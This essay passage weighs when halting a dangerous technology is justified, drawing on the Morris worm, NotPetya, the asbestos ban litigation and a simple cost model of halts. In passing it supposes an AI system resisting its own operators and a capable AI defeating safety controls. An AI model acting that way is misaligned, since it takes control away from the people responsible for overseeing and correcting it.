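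*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how the worm got into computers. Many computers ran a mail program called sendmail with a testing feature left on, which let the worm send commands instead of a message. Another program, which looked up information about users, had room for 512 characters of input. The worm sent it 536, and the excess spilled into a part of memory that controlled what the computer did next. The worm also guessed passwords, trying people's names, then a list of 432 words, then the computer's own dictionary. Some sites found that this broke more than half of their passwords.

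Morris's program caused trouble because too many copies ran at once, although he had written no instructions to damage anything. Each copy was supposed to check whether another was already running on the same computer, but one in seven kept running without checking, and the copies piled up until some machines could do nothing but run them.

Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. Newspapers reported 6,000, a figure that came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Staff there told a television crew that perhaps a tenth of MIT's computers were infected and that the internet had 60,000 computers, a tenth of which is 6,000. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, their account of MIT's response, admit that the tenth was "a pure guess". According to GAO (1989), the US Congress's auditor, a Harvard researcher who asked around thought 1,000 to 3,000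 was more accurate and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. Most of the cost was staff time.

Many people disconnected from the network. The Defense Communications Agency shut the gateways between Arpanet, the main research network, and Milnet, an unclassified military one, from 11:30 on Thursday morning until 11:00 on Friday. MIT's Media Lab stopped accepting outside email and announced that it would not resume until someone found a way to kill the virus and to tell everyone how without using email. Almost a month later, some sites had still not reconnected.

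Disconnecting a computer from the network protected it from the Morris worm but also prevented it from receiving patches. Researchers at Berkeley sent out the first patch before six on Thursday morning, but many of the people who needed it had disconnected. Eric Allman, who wrote sendmail, said in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that disconnecting had broken the main channel of communication and slowed recovery. MIT never cut its outside links. Spafford thought restricting communication to prevent another worm would be a mistake, because it would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people able to respond. Kurzweil later made much the same argument against broad bans.

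Most of these witnesses were trying to send out the fixes, so they saw the harm of disconnection more clearly than its benefit. Nobody seems to have measured how many infections the closed gateways prevented. The military was also able to disconnect for a day without giving up the network, and the agency cut the same links again at the end of November, when an intruder broke into a Milnet computer from Arpanet.

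Volunteers had done most of the work of stopping the worm, by telephoning and emailing people they already knew. Many administrators did not know whom to call. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, therefore founded the Computer Emergency Response Team, the first organisation of its kind, at Carnegie Mellon University. GAO dates the founding to mid-November, whereas Spafford says that the second break-in, on 29 November, prompted it. The team began with a coordination centre of five people and more than a hundred specialists on call. It could recommend measures but not impose them.

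The Morris worm is decent evidence that defence works, with one large reservation. Defenders deserve credit for clearing most sites within two days, but those sites still had their files because Morris chose not to delete them. Computer experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it erase files, or hide for weeks while altering them.

GAO also found weaknesses in patching as a defence. One manufacturer had to prepare about twelve versions of every patch for its different machines, and sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. Many of the people responsible for installing patches were researchers who looked after the computers part-time, and some feared that a new version would introduce new errors. Publishing a patch also revealed the flaw to intruders, so users had to install the patch before intruders exploited it. In late 1988 intruders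 got into computers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation through a flaw that Berkeley had patched in October. Mitre had missed one computer, and Livermore was still waiting for a patch from one of its suppliers.

GAO, the government's auditor, concluded that no technical fix then available would remove all the weaknesses and keep the network as open as researchers needed. It recommended better coordination and did not propose closing the network, in effect accepting the remaining risk.

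### A worm built to destroy

In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a worm that displayed a ransom demand but had no means of restoring victims' data. They hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. Andy Greenberg's Wired article *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) cites a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage.

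The shipping company Maersk lost almost its entire computer network. It had backups of most of its servers, but not of the machines that kept track of the network and controlled who could log in. Maersk had set about 150 of these machines to copy one another, assuming they would never all fail at once. The worm wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had knocked offline before the attack. Staff flew its data to England, and the company rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

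Three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had released a patch for one of the flaws the worm exploited. NotPetya still spread through companies that had installed the patch on most of their computers, because it also stole passwords from the machines it infected and used them to enter patched ones. Learning from attacks had made networks much safer since the Morris worm nearly thirty years earlier, but the same two failures, slow patching and exposed passwords, still let a worm through.

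Still, Maersk was carrying cargo again within weeks. It had lost software and records, but it could restore most of them from surviving copies, and the rest of the world could still sell it new computers. An accidental disconnection also helped a great deal, which counts against using the history of networks as an argument for staying connected.

### Where engineers refuse to connect

Some organisations have always isolated their systems deliberately. In 1988 the American government kept an air gap, meaning a physical separation, between its classified military systems and the internet. The Morris worm, which spread across the internet that year, did not reach them.

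The Idaho National Laboratory, an American government laboratory that studies how to protect power plants and other industrial sites, has turned the idea into a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Engineers who use it assume that a skilled and determined attacker will get into any network worth attacking. They begin by listing the few failures that their organisation could not survive. They then work out how an attacker could cause each one through digital equipment, and change the equipment so that a break-in can no longer cause it. They may disconnect the equipment or add a safeguard with no software in it, such as a mechanical relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever commands an intruder sends to the control computer.

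Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, gave similar advice about national security in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014). The fruit is digital technology, which both benefits and endangers the country. Danzig did not expect anyone to make complex digital systems secure. He wanted the government to give up some of their benefits where the stakes were highest, by limiting what the systems could do and keeping people and non-digital equipment involved. His minimum standard was that insecure computers must never leave the United States unable to act on a decision fundamental to its security.

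Danzig and the Idaho engineers would take a critical pump off the network without proof that a particular firewall will fail, so their advice bears directly on the inadequacy requirement. They presume that the firewall could fail, and anyone who wants the connection has to accept that presumption. The presumption is justified because the result would be so bad and little is lost by preventing it, since a pump can move water without the internet.

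The practice suggests a distinction between two kinds of failure. A failure is *recoverable* if the people who suffer it still have the means to repair the damage, as Maersk did. It is *intolerable* if even one would be too many. Adding up the damage and comparing it with the benefit, as Kurzweil did, makes sense for recoverable failures but is a poor guide to intolerable ones. A 1% chance each year of losing a week's work is a minor concern. If the failure is a ruined city, though, the same yearly chance gives about a 40% chance of at least one over fifty years, and the good years would not make up for it.

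Good preparation can turn an intolerable failure into a recoverable one. Patients may die if a hospital loses its computers for a week, but the hospital can get through that week if it has kept paper forms and staff who know how to use them. An advocate of ordinary controls can therefore recommend preparation instead of disconnection, and argue that it is often cheaper.

Isolation is an imperfect control as well. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, reached computers with no internet connection, most likely on a USB stick. Isolated computers also tend to get their patches late. None of these measures, including taking the pump offline, halts computer networking, so the record supports narrow refusals much better than broad ones. People who know networks well will refuse a connection to protect a single function, but none of them concluded that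 the networks should never have existed.

### How far the comparison stretches

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that most computer damage was repairable. A company can restore lost files from a copy, but people who die in an epidemic can't be brought back. Software is also unusually quick to fix. In 1988 a few people at Berkeley wrote a patch overnight and could send it to every connected computer at almost no cost. Defending people against a new virus means developing a vaccine, testing it, manufacturing it and giving it to hundreds of millions of people. Kurzweil himself noticed part of this difference when he told Congress, in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, that a bioterrorist does not have to put his "innovations" through the Food and Drug Administration, as defenders making a medicine do.

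The attackers were human too, and most of them did not want to destroy everything they could reach. Morris's worm did not damage files. Criminals who demand ransoms need victims who can still pay, and governments that attack one another's networks risk retaliation. Police could also arrest some attackers. These restraints would be weaker for an attacker who wanted mass death, and might not apply at all to an AI system resisting its own operators.

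Defenders also had plenty of practice. The first emergency response team was formed after a worm that destroyed nothing, and people learned something from every later attack. Hanson's case for waiting depends on similar small failures happening first. But if a technology's first serious failure kills millions of people, its lessons come too late to prevent those deaths.

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses are not lethal, and he thought it strengthened his case. Because viruses rarely kill anyone, more people are willing to write them and everyone else is fairly relaxed about stopping them, yet defence has worked tolerably well. He expected law enforcement and technological defences to be "hundreds of times more intense" against a self-copying danger that could kill many people, and probably more successful.

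Kurzweil is right that fear produces effort, but it may not produce enough. Suppose the effort made each attack a thousand times less likely to succeed, but a successful attack did a million times as much harm. The expected harm from each attack would then be a thousand times higher. Attacks might be rarer, as Kurzweil suggests, but they would have to be more than a thousand times rarer for the total expected harm to fall. He also assumes that the effort comes in time, which has not been true of pandemic defences so far.

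If people respond to lethal technologies much more forcefully than they did to computer viruses, part of their response will probably be to restrict access to those technologies, which is what Kurzweil was arguing against. Governments, for example, responded to nuclear weapons with nonproliferation rather than relying only on better shelters.

### When AI finds the flaws

The comparison with networked computers can now be tested in computer security itself, because AI systems have become very good at finding software flaws. Defenders have used them heavily. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly twenty times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). In October, AI helped to uncover widespread flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. In November,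 a start-up called Calif used AI to help find a serious bug in Java, which many large companies depend on, and Oracle, which owns Java, issued an update.

This patching can itself cause outages. In mid-November, failures hit Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase's payments, Apple's app store and the network of the Federal Aviation Administration, which stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported for the Associated Press that several of the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The government saw no sign that attackers had caused the failures or that they were linked. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI had played no part.

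The clearest case of a patch doing harm was at the National Security Agency, where an internal network for classified information went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems patched after the PHP alert had failed to restart properly, and that this had happened at the agency. Evidently, a secret network kept apart from the internet can still be affected by flaws in ordinary software and by the patches meant to fix them.

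These outages were mild compared with a catastrophe scenario. People missed flights and payments arrived late, but most services were back within days. They are the kind of recoverable failure Kapoor and Narayanan would expect from a society strengthening its defences in a hurry. Senator Mark Warner, a critic of the administration's handling of AI, also saw good reason to believe the outages were an unintended result of trying to make systems safer.

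Repair may not keep up with attack. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. Google reported the same week that hackers were using language models to analyze patches, find the flaws they repair and attack anyone who had not yet installed them. GAO described the same race between patching and attack in 1989, when intruders had to work out the flaw themselves. An attacker with AI can now do that much faster, but a hospital still has to find someone to install the patch and check that nothing has broken.

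Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could again upset the balance between attackers and defenders. They worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and they think the industry's current schemes to help defenders, such as OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, are insufficient. They hope AI will end up helping defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers did. That may happen, particularly for companies that can search their own code before anyone else does, because a flaw they find and repair is gone for good. AI is less likely to help an organisation that has no one to read the results.

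## What happened when a law required proof that lesser measures would fail?

From 1976 to 2016, American chemical law included a rule very close to the inadequacy requirement. The Toxic Substances Control Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict or ban a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, but required it to use "the least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately. To ban a chemical, the EPA had to show that milder measures would not be enough.

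The agency chose asbestos as its test case. The evidence of harm was strong enough that asbestos should have qualified for a ban if any substance could. Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that manufacturers had put in insulation, cement pipes, roofing and brake linings. Its dust can cause lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs) and asbestosis (scarring of the lungs). *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild 2023), a law professor's history of the case, dates the first evidence of extra cancers among American asbestos workers to the 1930s and broad scientific agreement about the danger to the 1960s.

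The EPA started work on its asbestos ban in 1979 and issued it ten years later. It covered almost all asbestos products and was due to take effect in three stages by 1996. The agency expected the ban to save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if lives saved later were given less weight, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court just below the Supreme Court, struck down most of the ban.

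### A ladder with a ban at the top

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit accepted that asbestos is toxic and that the EPA was the right agency to deal with it, but objected to how the agency had reached a ban.

The act listed the measures available to the EPA, starting with a total ban, then limits on quantity, bans on particular uses, warning labels, record-keeping and several others, and ending with a duty to notify buyers and replace or buy back the product. The judges read this list as running from the most burdensome measure to the least. They considered a ban the most burdensome because, unlike even a strict safety rule, it gives a manufacturer no chance to invest and comply. In their view, the EPA should have started with the least burdensome measure and worked out the costs and benefits of each in turn. To justify a ban, it had to show that the ban would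 reduce the risk enough and that the lesser measures "would not do the job".

The statute's list is less orderly than the judges made it sound. It puts labels above rules on commercial use, although a label usually costs a manufacturer less than a rule forbidding a way of using the product. But the general idea does not depend on the exact order.

The judges said that Congress had not asked for zero risk. The EPA was supposed to decide what residual risk was acceptable and then choose the least burdensome way to get there. It had never set that level or calculated the risk under intermediate rules, because it believed that asbestos could cause cancer at any exposure. As a result, the judges could not tell whether a milder rule would have been enough.

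The standard of proof was lower than the ladder might suggest. The act required "substantial evidence", which the court, quoting the Supreme Court, described as less than the weight of the evidence. The EPA could win even if a reasonable person might have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same record. The court added that a ban carried a heavier burden than a milder rule. Still, the standard was much closer to the moderate reading of "inadequate", that controls probably will not work well enough, than to proof that they cannot work.

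### Two worlds and the ones between them

The EPA had compared having no further regulation under the act with ending all manufacture of asbestos products. It had considered and rejected labels, stricter workplace rules and leaving the problem to other agencies, without calculating how many lives any of them would save. The five options it analysed in detail were all bans, differing only in when they took effect.

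The judges called this a comparison of "two static worlds". It showed that a ban might be better than the existing rules, but not whether something in between would be better than both. They added that requiring only that a ban make people safer would be "no standard at all", since banning almost any product would help a little.

A ban's estimated benefit can be much smaller when it is compared with stricter controls instead of no new rules. The EPA expected that banning asbestos in brakes and similar products would save about 102 lives. The manufacturers argued that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure from these products by as much as 90%. If a 90% cut in exposure reduced deaths by the same proportion, controls would save about 92 of those lives and a ban would save only about 10 more. The ban might still be justified, but its supporters could count only those 10 lives in its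 favor.

A catastrophe scenario alone makes the same comparison the EPA made, between a technology without new safeguards and no technology at all. The court's objection to that comparison is a good one whatever the subject. It does not show that intermediate measures would work, and the judges did not say they would. They thought the EPA might well be right that workplace controls were insufficient, but the agency had only asserted this when it could have supported it with calculations.

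The EPA argued, among other things, that workplace rules would fail because the government would not enforce them properly. The judges rejected this argument, saying that an agency should assume reasonable efforts at enforcement and that the answer to poor enforcement is better enforcement. This assumption makes some sense as a rule for government agencies, since otherwise an agency could justify any ban by neglecting its other duties. But it is a poor way to estimate danger, because a worker whose employer ignores a dust limit still breathes the dust, and the EPA had said that contractors seldom complied with workplace safety rules. Anyone who applies the court's test to other technologies would have to decide whether to keep this assumption, which excludes one of the most common ways controls fail.

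### The deaths a ban might cause

The court also asked what would replace asbestos. New cars posed little difficulty because most already came with brakes designed to work without it. Older cars had brakes designed around asbestos, and a researcher who co-wrote a study for the EPA warned that asbestos-free replacements would cause more skidding and more traffic deaths. The EPA had not compared those deaths with the cancers the ban would prevent, and had relied on another agency to regulate the new brakes later.

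Asbestos cement pipe raised a similar problem, because its most likely replacement was PVC, a plastic made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. The EPA conceded that making PVC pipe might carry as high a lifetime cancer risk as making asbestos pipe. The judges wrote that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its substitute causes it. They expected the EPA to respond when someone produced credible evidence that a replacement was dangerous, but not to test every possible replacement.

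The EPA argued that banning asbestos products with no substitute would do no harm, because a company could apply for a waiver to keep using asbestos if industry failed to invent a replacement in time. The court noted that the waiver shifted the burden of proof from the EPA, which had to show why a company should stop, to the company, which would have to show why it should be allowed to continue. The EPA also planned to grant waivers only in very limited circumstances.

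The ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. The ban on shingles would statistically save a third of a life at a cost of at least $23 million. In a footnote, the judges remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many Americans over the same thirteen years as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

The toothpick comparison is unfair to the EPA's case, but it relies on the EPA's own figures. Asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear, and the agency had counted only lives saved up to 2000. It treated the rest as "unquantified benefits" and used them to defend the costs. The court said that such benefits could tip the balance in a close case but could not serve as a "trump card". It also pointed out that a twenty-year-old starting work in 1991 would still be at risk more than thirty years after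 the EPA had stopped counting. The true benefits were larger than the EPA's figures, and the agency lost partly because it had not tried to estimate the difference.

### What the court let stand

The judges upheld the ban for products that nobody in the United States was making or importing when the EPA issued the rule. They also held that the agency could ban future uses of asbestos, including those not yet invented. The manufacturers had objected, with some reason, that nobody can weigh the costs and benefits of a product that doesn't exist. The court replied that the act covered chemicals that "will" present a risk as well as those that already did, and that a company with a good new use could ask for a waiver.

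So the EPA succeeded where it had the least information about costs. A product that does not exist has no users who would lose it under a ban. But the case for banning unknown asbestos products rested on long experience with known ones, and an entirely new technology has no such record.

### Was the test impossible to pass?

The EPA did not reissue the asbestos rule. Officials first told Congress that the ban was "not a dead issue". By 1994 they were saying that the court had set an unrealistically high bar for evidence, and that cost-benefit analysis could never satisfy its reading of "least burdensome". They then told GAO, the congressional auditor, that they would most likely not attempt another comprehensive ban under that section of the act. According to Rothschild, the agency attempted none before Congress changed the law.

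Most people concluded that if a ban on asbestos could not meet the law's standard, no ban could. In 2009 Senator Max Baucus complained that a ten-year analysis and a 45,000-page record had not been enough to ban a substance everyone knew was hazardous.

Rothschild disputes this, citing internal EPA records from the National Archives, some of which the government released only after she requested them. She found that most of the ten years were not spent on analysis. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, blocked the ban after lobbying by the asbestos industry and made the EPA refer the problem to the workplace safety regulator.

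Rothschild also found that the EPA had undercounted the harm. Officials ignored the risk to the general population, left out diseases they knew asbestos caused, and assumed that masks and other protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure, though many of the agency's own experts disagreed. They then refused to put a money value on the lives they did count, partly because they objected to cost-benefit analysis on principle. Rothschild concludes that the EPA could have shown that the ban's benefits exceeded its costs, using information and methods available at the time.

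The EPA's published totals make her conclusion easier to believe. The ban would have cost an average of roughly $2 million to $5 million for each life the agency expected it to save by 2000. The agency had put its strongest and weakest cases into the same rule. The startling prices that the judges quoted came from particular products, such as pipe and shingles, while nearly three-quarters of the expected benefit came from brakes and similar products, which were much cheaper to ban.

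Rothschild's evidence on costs and benefits is good, but it does less to answer the court's other objection, that the EPA had not evaluated lesser measures. She says the court struck down the ban primarily because the EPA had failed to justify its costs, but the judges wrote in their conclusion that the failure to evaluate lesser measures concerned them most. An agency could prove that a ban was worth its cost compared with doing nothing and still lose, because a dust limit might have saved nearly as many lives for less money. To meet the whole test, the EPA would also have had to estimate how many people would die under each of the milder rules.

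The EPA probably could have made such an estimate for some products. A full count of the harm is most of what the estimate requires, and the agency had already studied exposure among the workers who made, fitted and removed the products. The judges encouraged the agency, saying that the ban on asbestos brakes in new vehicles appeared reasonable and that they might have upheld it if the EPA had properly considered the alternatives. The EPA might well have lost again on pipe and shingles, but nobody knows, because it never went back with a better analysis.

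The claim that the test was impossible to meet therefore rests on one weak case that the EPA lost. But a demanding requirement can be possible to meet and still prevent bans, partly by discouraging people from trying to meet it. The EPA had spent a decade on asbestos and had thousands of other chemicals to deal with, so its reluctance to try again is understandable. That reluctance could do serious harm if the next chemical was as dangerous as asbestos, so a fair account of the requirement's drawbacks has to include the bans that nobody proposed.

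### After Congress removed the phrase

With the EPA inactive, states had passed more than 1,100 laws on harmful chemicals by the 2010s, and manufacturers wanted a single national standard instead. This gave Democrats and Republicans something to trade. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" wording and told the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, and to consider them later when choosing what to do about it. In return, federal decisions would override many state controls. Rothschild considers this a bad deal for Democrats, who gave up strong state laws to solve a problem they had misdiagnosed. She would have preferred the European approach, which puts more of the burden on industry.

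In March 2024, the EPA issued a new rule banning the remaining uses of chrysotile, the most common kind of asbestos, in products such as gaskets, replacement brakes and the filters that some plants use to make chlorine. Companies have between a few months and several years to comply, depending on the product. The Trump administration began reconsidering the rule in 2025 but dropped the effort that July, according to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, a lawyer's account (Gelman, 2026). Chemical companies' associations argued in court that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and several public health groups argued that it did not go far enough.

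On 19 November 2026 the same appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, dismissed all of these challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). It found that the challengers lacked standing, meaning they had not shown that the rule would injure them. The industry associations did not identify which of their members it would harm, and the union did not name any exposed workers. The ban remains in force, but the judges did not decide whether the EPA had justified it, so the outcome is not evidence that the agency can now pass the old test or that it no longer has to.

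Another ruling from that court two months earlier suggests that some of the old test survives. In *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the judges threw out a 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. The rule had banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. Jones (2026) reports in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* that the court held that the amended act still lets the EPA go only as far as necessary to remove an unreasonable risk, and that the agency must show such a risk for each use. The EPA had judged the chemical as a whole. Its 2020 evaluation had found no unreasonable risk to health from six of the uses, according to Bergeson (2026) in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*.

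The judges also faulted the EPA for assuming that workers do not wear protective equipment. In the 1980s the agency had assumed nearly the opposite about asbestos, which made its own ban look less useful. Both disputes were about how people behave at work, which someone could have investigated by visiting workplaces. In *The East Fork Decision*, a lawyers' summary of the implications, Bergeson (2026) expects courts to insist on a strong record and says that the EPA cannot dismiss evidence without a robust reason.

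Courts can require an agency to justify leaving a risk alone as well as acting on it. A different appeals court sent back the EPA's rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*.

### Necessity in other courts

American courts ask similar questions, with very different results. The strictness of the constitutional test depends on what the government wants to restrict. If a law limits speech because of its content, the government must usually show that no less restrictive means would achieve its purpose, and it often fails. An ordinary business regulation needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet away from abortion clinic entrances.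 The law did not single out any message, so the test was milder, but the state still had to show that measures less restrictive of speech would fail, not just that its chosen measure was easier. The justices noted that Massachusetts had hardly tried prosecuting the people who blocked the doors.

Congress chose to make bans difficult in the 1976 act by giving chemical manufacturers a similar protection, which the Constitution does not require for them.

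European Union law applies a proportionality test to its own legislation and to many national rules. A measure must be suitable for its aim, no more burdensome than necessary, and not excessive in relation to the benefit. As written, the test includes a "least burdensome" requirement like the American one. But the European Court of Justice gave lawmakers wide discretion when it reviewed a ban that European governments had imposed in the 1980s on certain growth hormones for livestock. Drug companies objected that advice to consumers would be enough and that a ban would create a black market. The court upheld the ban in its 1990 *Fedesa* judgment, saying that a court should intervene in such matters only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

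The two legal systems used nearly the same wording within a year of each other, but one court struck down a ban and the other upheld one. Much of the difference came from how closely the judges were willing to check the government's reasoning. Anyone who proposes an inadequacy requirement for a dangerous technology should therefore say who will decide whether it has been met and how much benefit of the doubt they will give.

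### Why asbestos was an easier case

The EPA had an unusual amount of evidence about asbestos. Its advisers reviewed more than a hundred studies of people the dust had already harmed. Analysts could use these studies to estimate how many more workers would fall ill at a given level of exposure, and so compare a dust limit with a ban. Even so, the EPA struggled to quantify the benefits of banning asbestos. Advocates of halting a new technology will struggle much more, because nobody has comparable cases for a disaster that has never happened. The benefits they have in mind are almost entirely the kind the court would consider only to settle a close call.

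Asbestos also kills gradually, so regulators could tighten the workplace limit as people continued to fall ill. They began in 1971 with 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of air. By 1991 they had lowered the limit to 0.2 and were considering 0.1. These changes came too late for workers who had already breathed the dust. Regulators would not have the same chance to correct a rule that failed to prevent a sudden catastrophe.

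The court required the EPA to work out what lesser measures would achieve before it banned asbestos, but not to try them all first. In principle, someone could do the same for a danger with no history by modelling how each safeguard might fail and asking experts how likely that is. But when the judges rejected the EPA's reasoning about pipes, they dismissed "musings and conjecture" and wanted more than speculation from experts, particularly where lives were at stake. That was reasonable for asbestos, because the agency could have taken measurements, but experts' reasoning may be most of the evidence available about an unprecedented catastrophe.

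## How likely must failure of controls be before a halt is justified?

Experts can seldom say precisely how likely controls are to fail to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. The chance of failure that would justify a halt depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and what would be lost by halting. Sometimes a very rough estimate is enough, because all the plausible values may be above that threshold, or all below it.

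A simple model of the decision needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the risk pathway stays open.
- *f* is the chance that ordinary controls fail to close it.
- *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- *H* is the added cost of a halt, including the benefits that people give up.
- *s* is the chance that the halt holds.

Assume that the controls stay in force with or without a halt. Without one, the catastrophe happens only if the controls fail and the open pathway then leads to disaster, so the expected loss is p × f × L. A halt that holds removes this loss, while a halt that collapses leaves it unchanged. On average, then, halting saves s × p × f × L, and it costs H. Halting is better when

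f > H / (p × s × L)

Suppose p = 0.1, L = 1,000, H = 20 and s = 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but the catastrophe is fifty times as bad as the halt. The threshold is 20 divided by 90, or about 0.22, so halting is the better choice if the controls have more than about a 22% chance of failing, even if they would probably work.

Someone who thinks the pathway alone justifies a halt is assuming that f = 1. On that assumption, the halt saves 90 and loses 20, so it looks worthwhile. But if the controls fail only one time in ten, the halt saves 9 on average and still loses 20.

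Demanding proof that controls cannot work makes the opposite mistake by setting the threshold for f near 1. If f is 0.5, the halt saves 45 at a cost of 20, but the demand for proof would rule it out because controls that succeed half the time can work. A threshold near 1 makes sense only when the halt costs almost as much as it would save with no controls at all, which in this example means an H close to 90.

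Equivalently, halting is better when the residual risk, p × f, is above H / (s × L), which is about 2.2% here. This version also covers controls that reduce a danger without removing it. The treatment plant in the river example cut the yearly chance of poisoning from one in fifty to one in five thousand, so its f is 0.01.

Researchers' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are usually closer to residual risk than to p. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Respondents who expected safeguards to help had presumably allowed for them already, so treating the 10% as p and multiplying it by f would count the safeguards twice. A 10% residual risk is far above 2.2%, but the 2.2%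 comes from invented values of L and H.

### Changing the stakes

The threshold depends strongly on p and L. The table shows the chance of failure above which a halt is better, with H fixed at 20 and s at 0.9.

| | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | never | never | 0.22 |
| p = 0.1 | never | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.044 | 0.0044 |

"Never" means that the formula gives a number above 1, so a halt would do more harm than it prevented even if the controls were certain to fail. At the opposite corner of the table, a halt is justified even if the controls work 99% of the time.

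A halt that is likely to collapse also needs a stronger case. In the original example, lowering s from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the threshold from 0.22 to 0.67, and the threshold reaches 1 when s is 0.2.

Some opponents of stopping AI now argue mainly that p is low. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) writes that there is no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) If he is right, the danger of the next three years cannot justify a halt, however bad the controls are. Starting a halt during those years could still make sense if work done then leads to dangerous systems later, or if governments need that long to arrange it.

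### Twenty routes instead of one

A technology that could cause one catastrophe can often cause others. Suppose it has twenty independent pathways to catastrophe, and controls have a 95% chance of blocking each one. The chance that they block all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance that at least one stays open, even though each pathway looks well guarded when examined alone.

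If the chance p that an open pathway ends in catastrophe is 0.1, each pathway leaves a residual risk of 0.5%, and the twenty together leave about 9.5%. With a threshold of 2.2%, no single pathway would justify a halt, but one halt that closed all twenty would be easily justified. It would be unnecessary only if controls failed on each pathway no more than about 1% of the time. Each of Buterin's answers to AI 2027 could therefore be sound and the total risk still be too high.

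Long lists can also exaggerate the danger. Anyone can turn one route into twenty by describing it in more detail, with the same virus released at an airport, a station, a stadium and so on. If the twenty versions only divide up the original danger of 0.1, each has a p of 0.005, and the residual risk of the whole list is back to roughly 0.5%. A longer list strengthens the case for a halt only if the new entries add to the total danger.

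The failures may not be independent either. If a single fault with a 5% chance of occurring would defeat all the controls at once, the total risk from the twenty pathways is about 4.4% instead of 9.5%. Each control is just as likely to fail, but the controls fail together, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower.

Several controls on the same pathway have the opposite effect. If three independent safeguards each fail 30% of the time, an attacker gets past all three only 2.7% of the time, so mediocre controls can add up to a good defence. A common fault does more harm here, because it makes the controls fail together. In 2011, the tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant disabled nearly all of its backup generators.

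### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows p or f for an unprecedented catastrophe. Using a best guess for each can understate the risk, because both may be high in the same circumstances. A very capable AI system, for instance, might be more likely to cause a catastrophe and also better at defeating controls. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, one where p is 0.19 and f is 0.39, and another where both are 0.01. The average p is 0.1 and the average f is 0.2, just below the threshold of 0.22. But the average residual risk is 3.7%, well above the line of 2.2%. Anyone who estimates p and f separately should check whether they rise together.

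Extinction also differs from other losses because nobody is left to recover from it. One response is to make L enormous, but then the result depends on differences between tiny probabilities, which hardly anyone can tell apart for an event that has never happened. If L is a million, a pathway with a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe has the same 0.22 threshold as the original example, but if the chance is one in a million, no halt is justified.

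Irreversibility is a stronger reason to halt a technology when people would learn something by waiting. Since a technology halted by mistake can be restarted but an extinction can't be undone, a pause may be worthwhile even when f seems slightly below the threshold, as long as people are likely to learn during the pause whether controls work.

How much developers would learn about safety during a pause depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides growing computing power among customers, better models and safety research. A regulator wants to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe and delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't catch up. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the cap, so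 research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company did nothing but safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them together about 17 months. The company has 30 months, because development would take 18 at full speed and the regulator permits 12 of delay. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take longer than that, and the regulator could not meet both goals.

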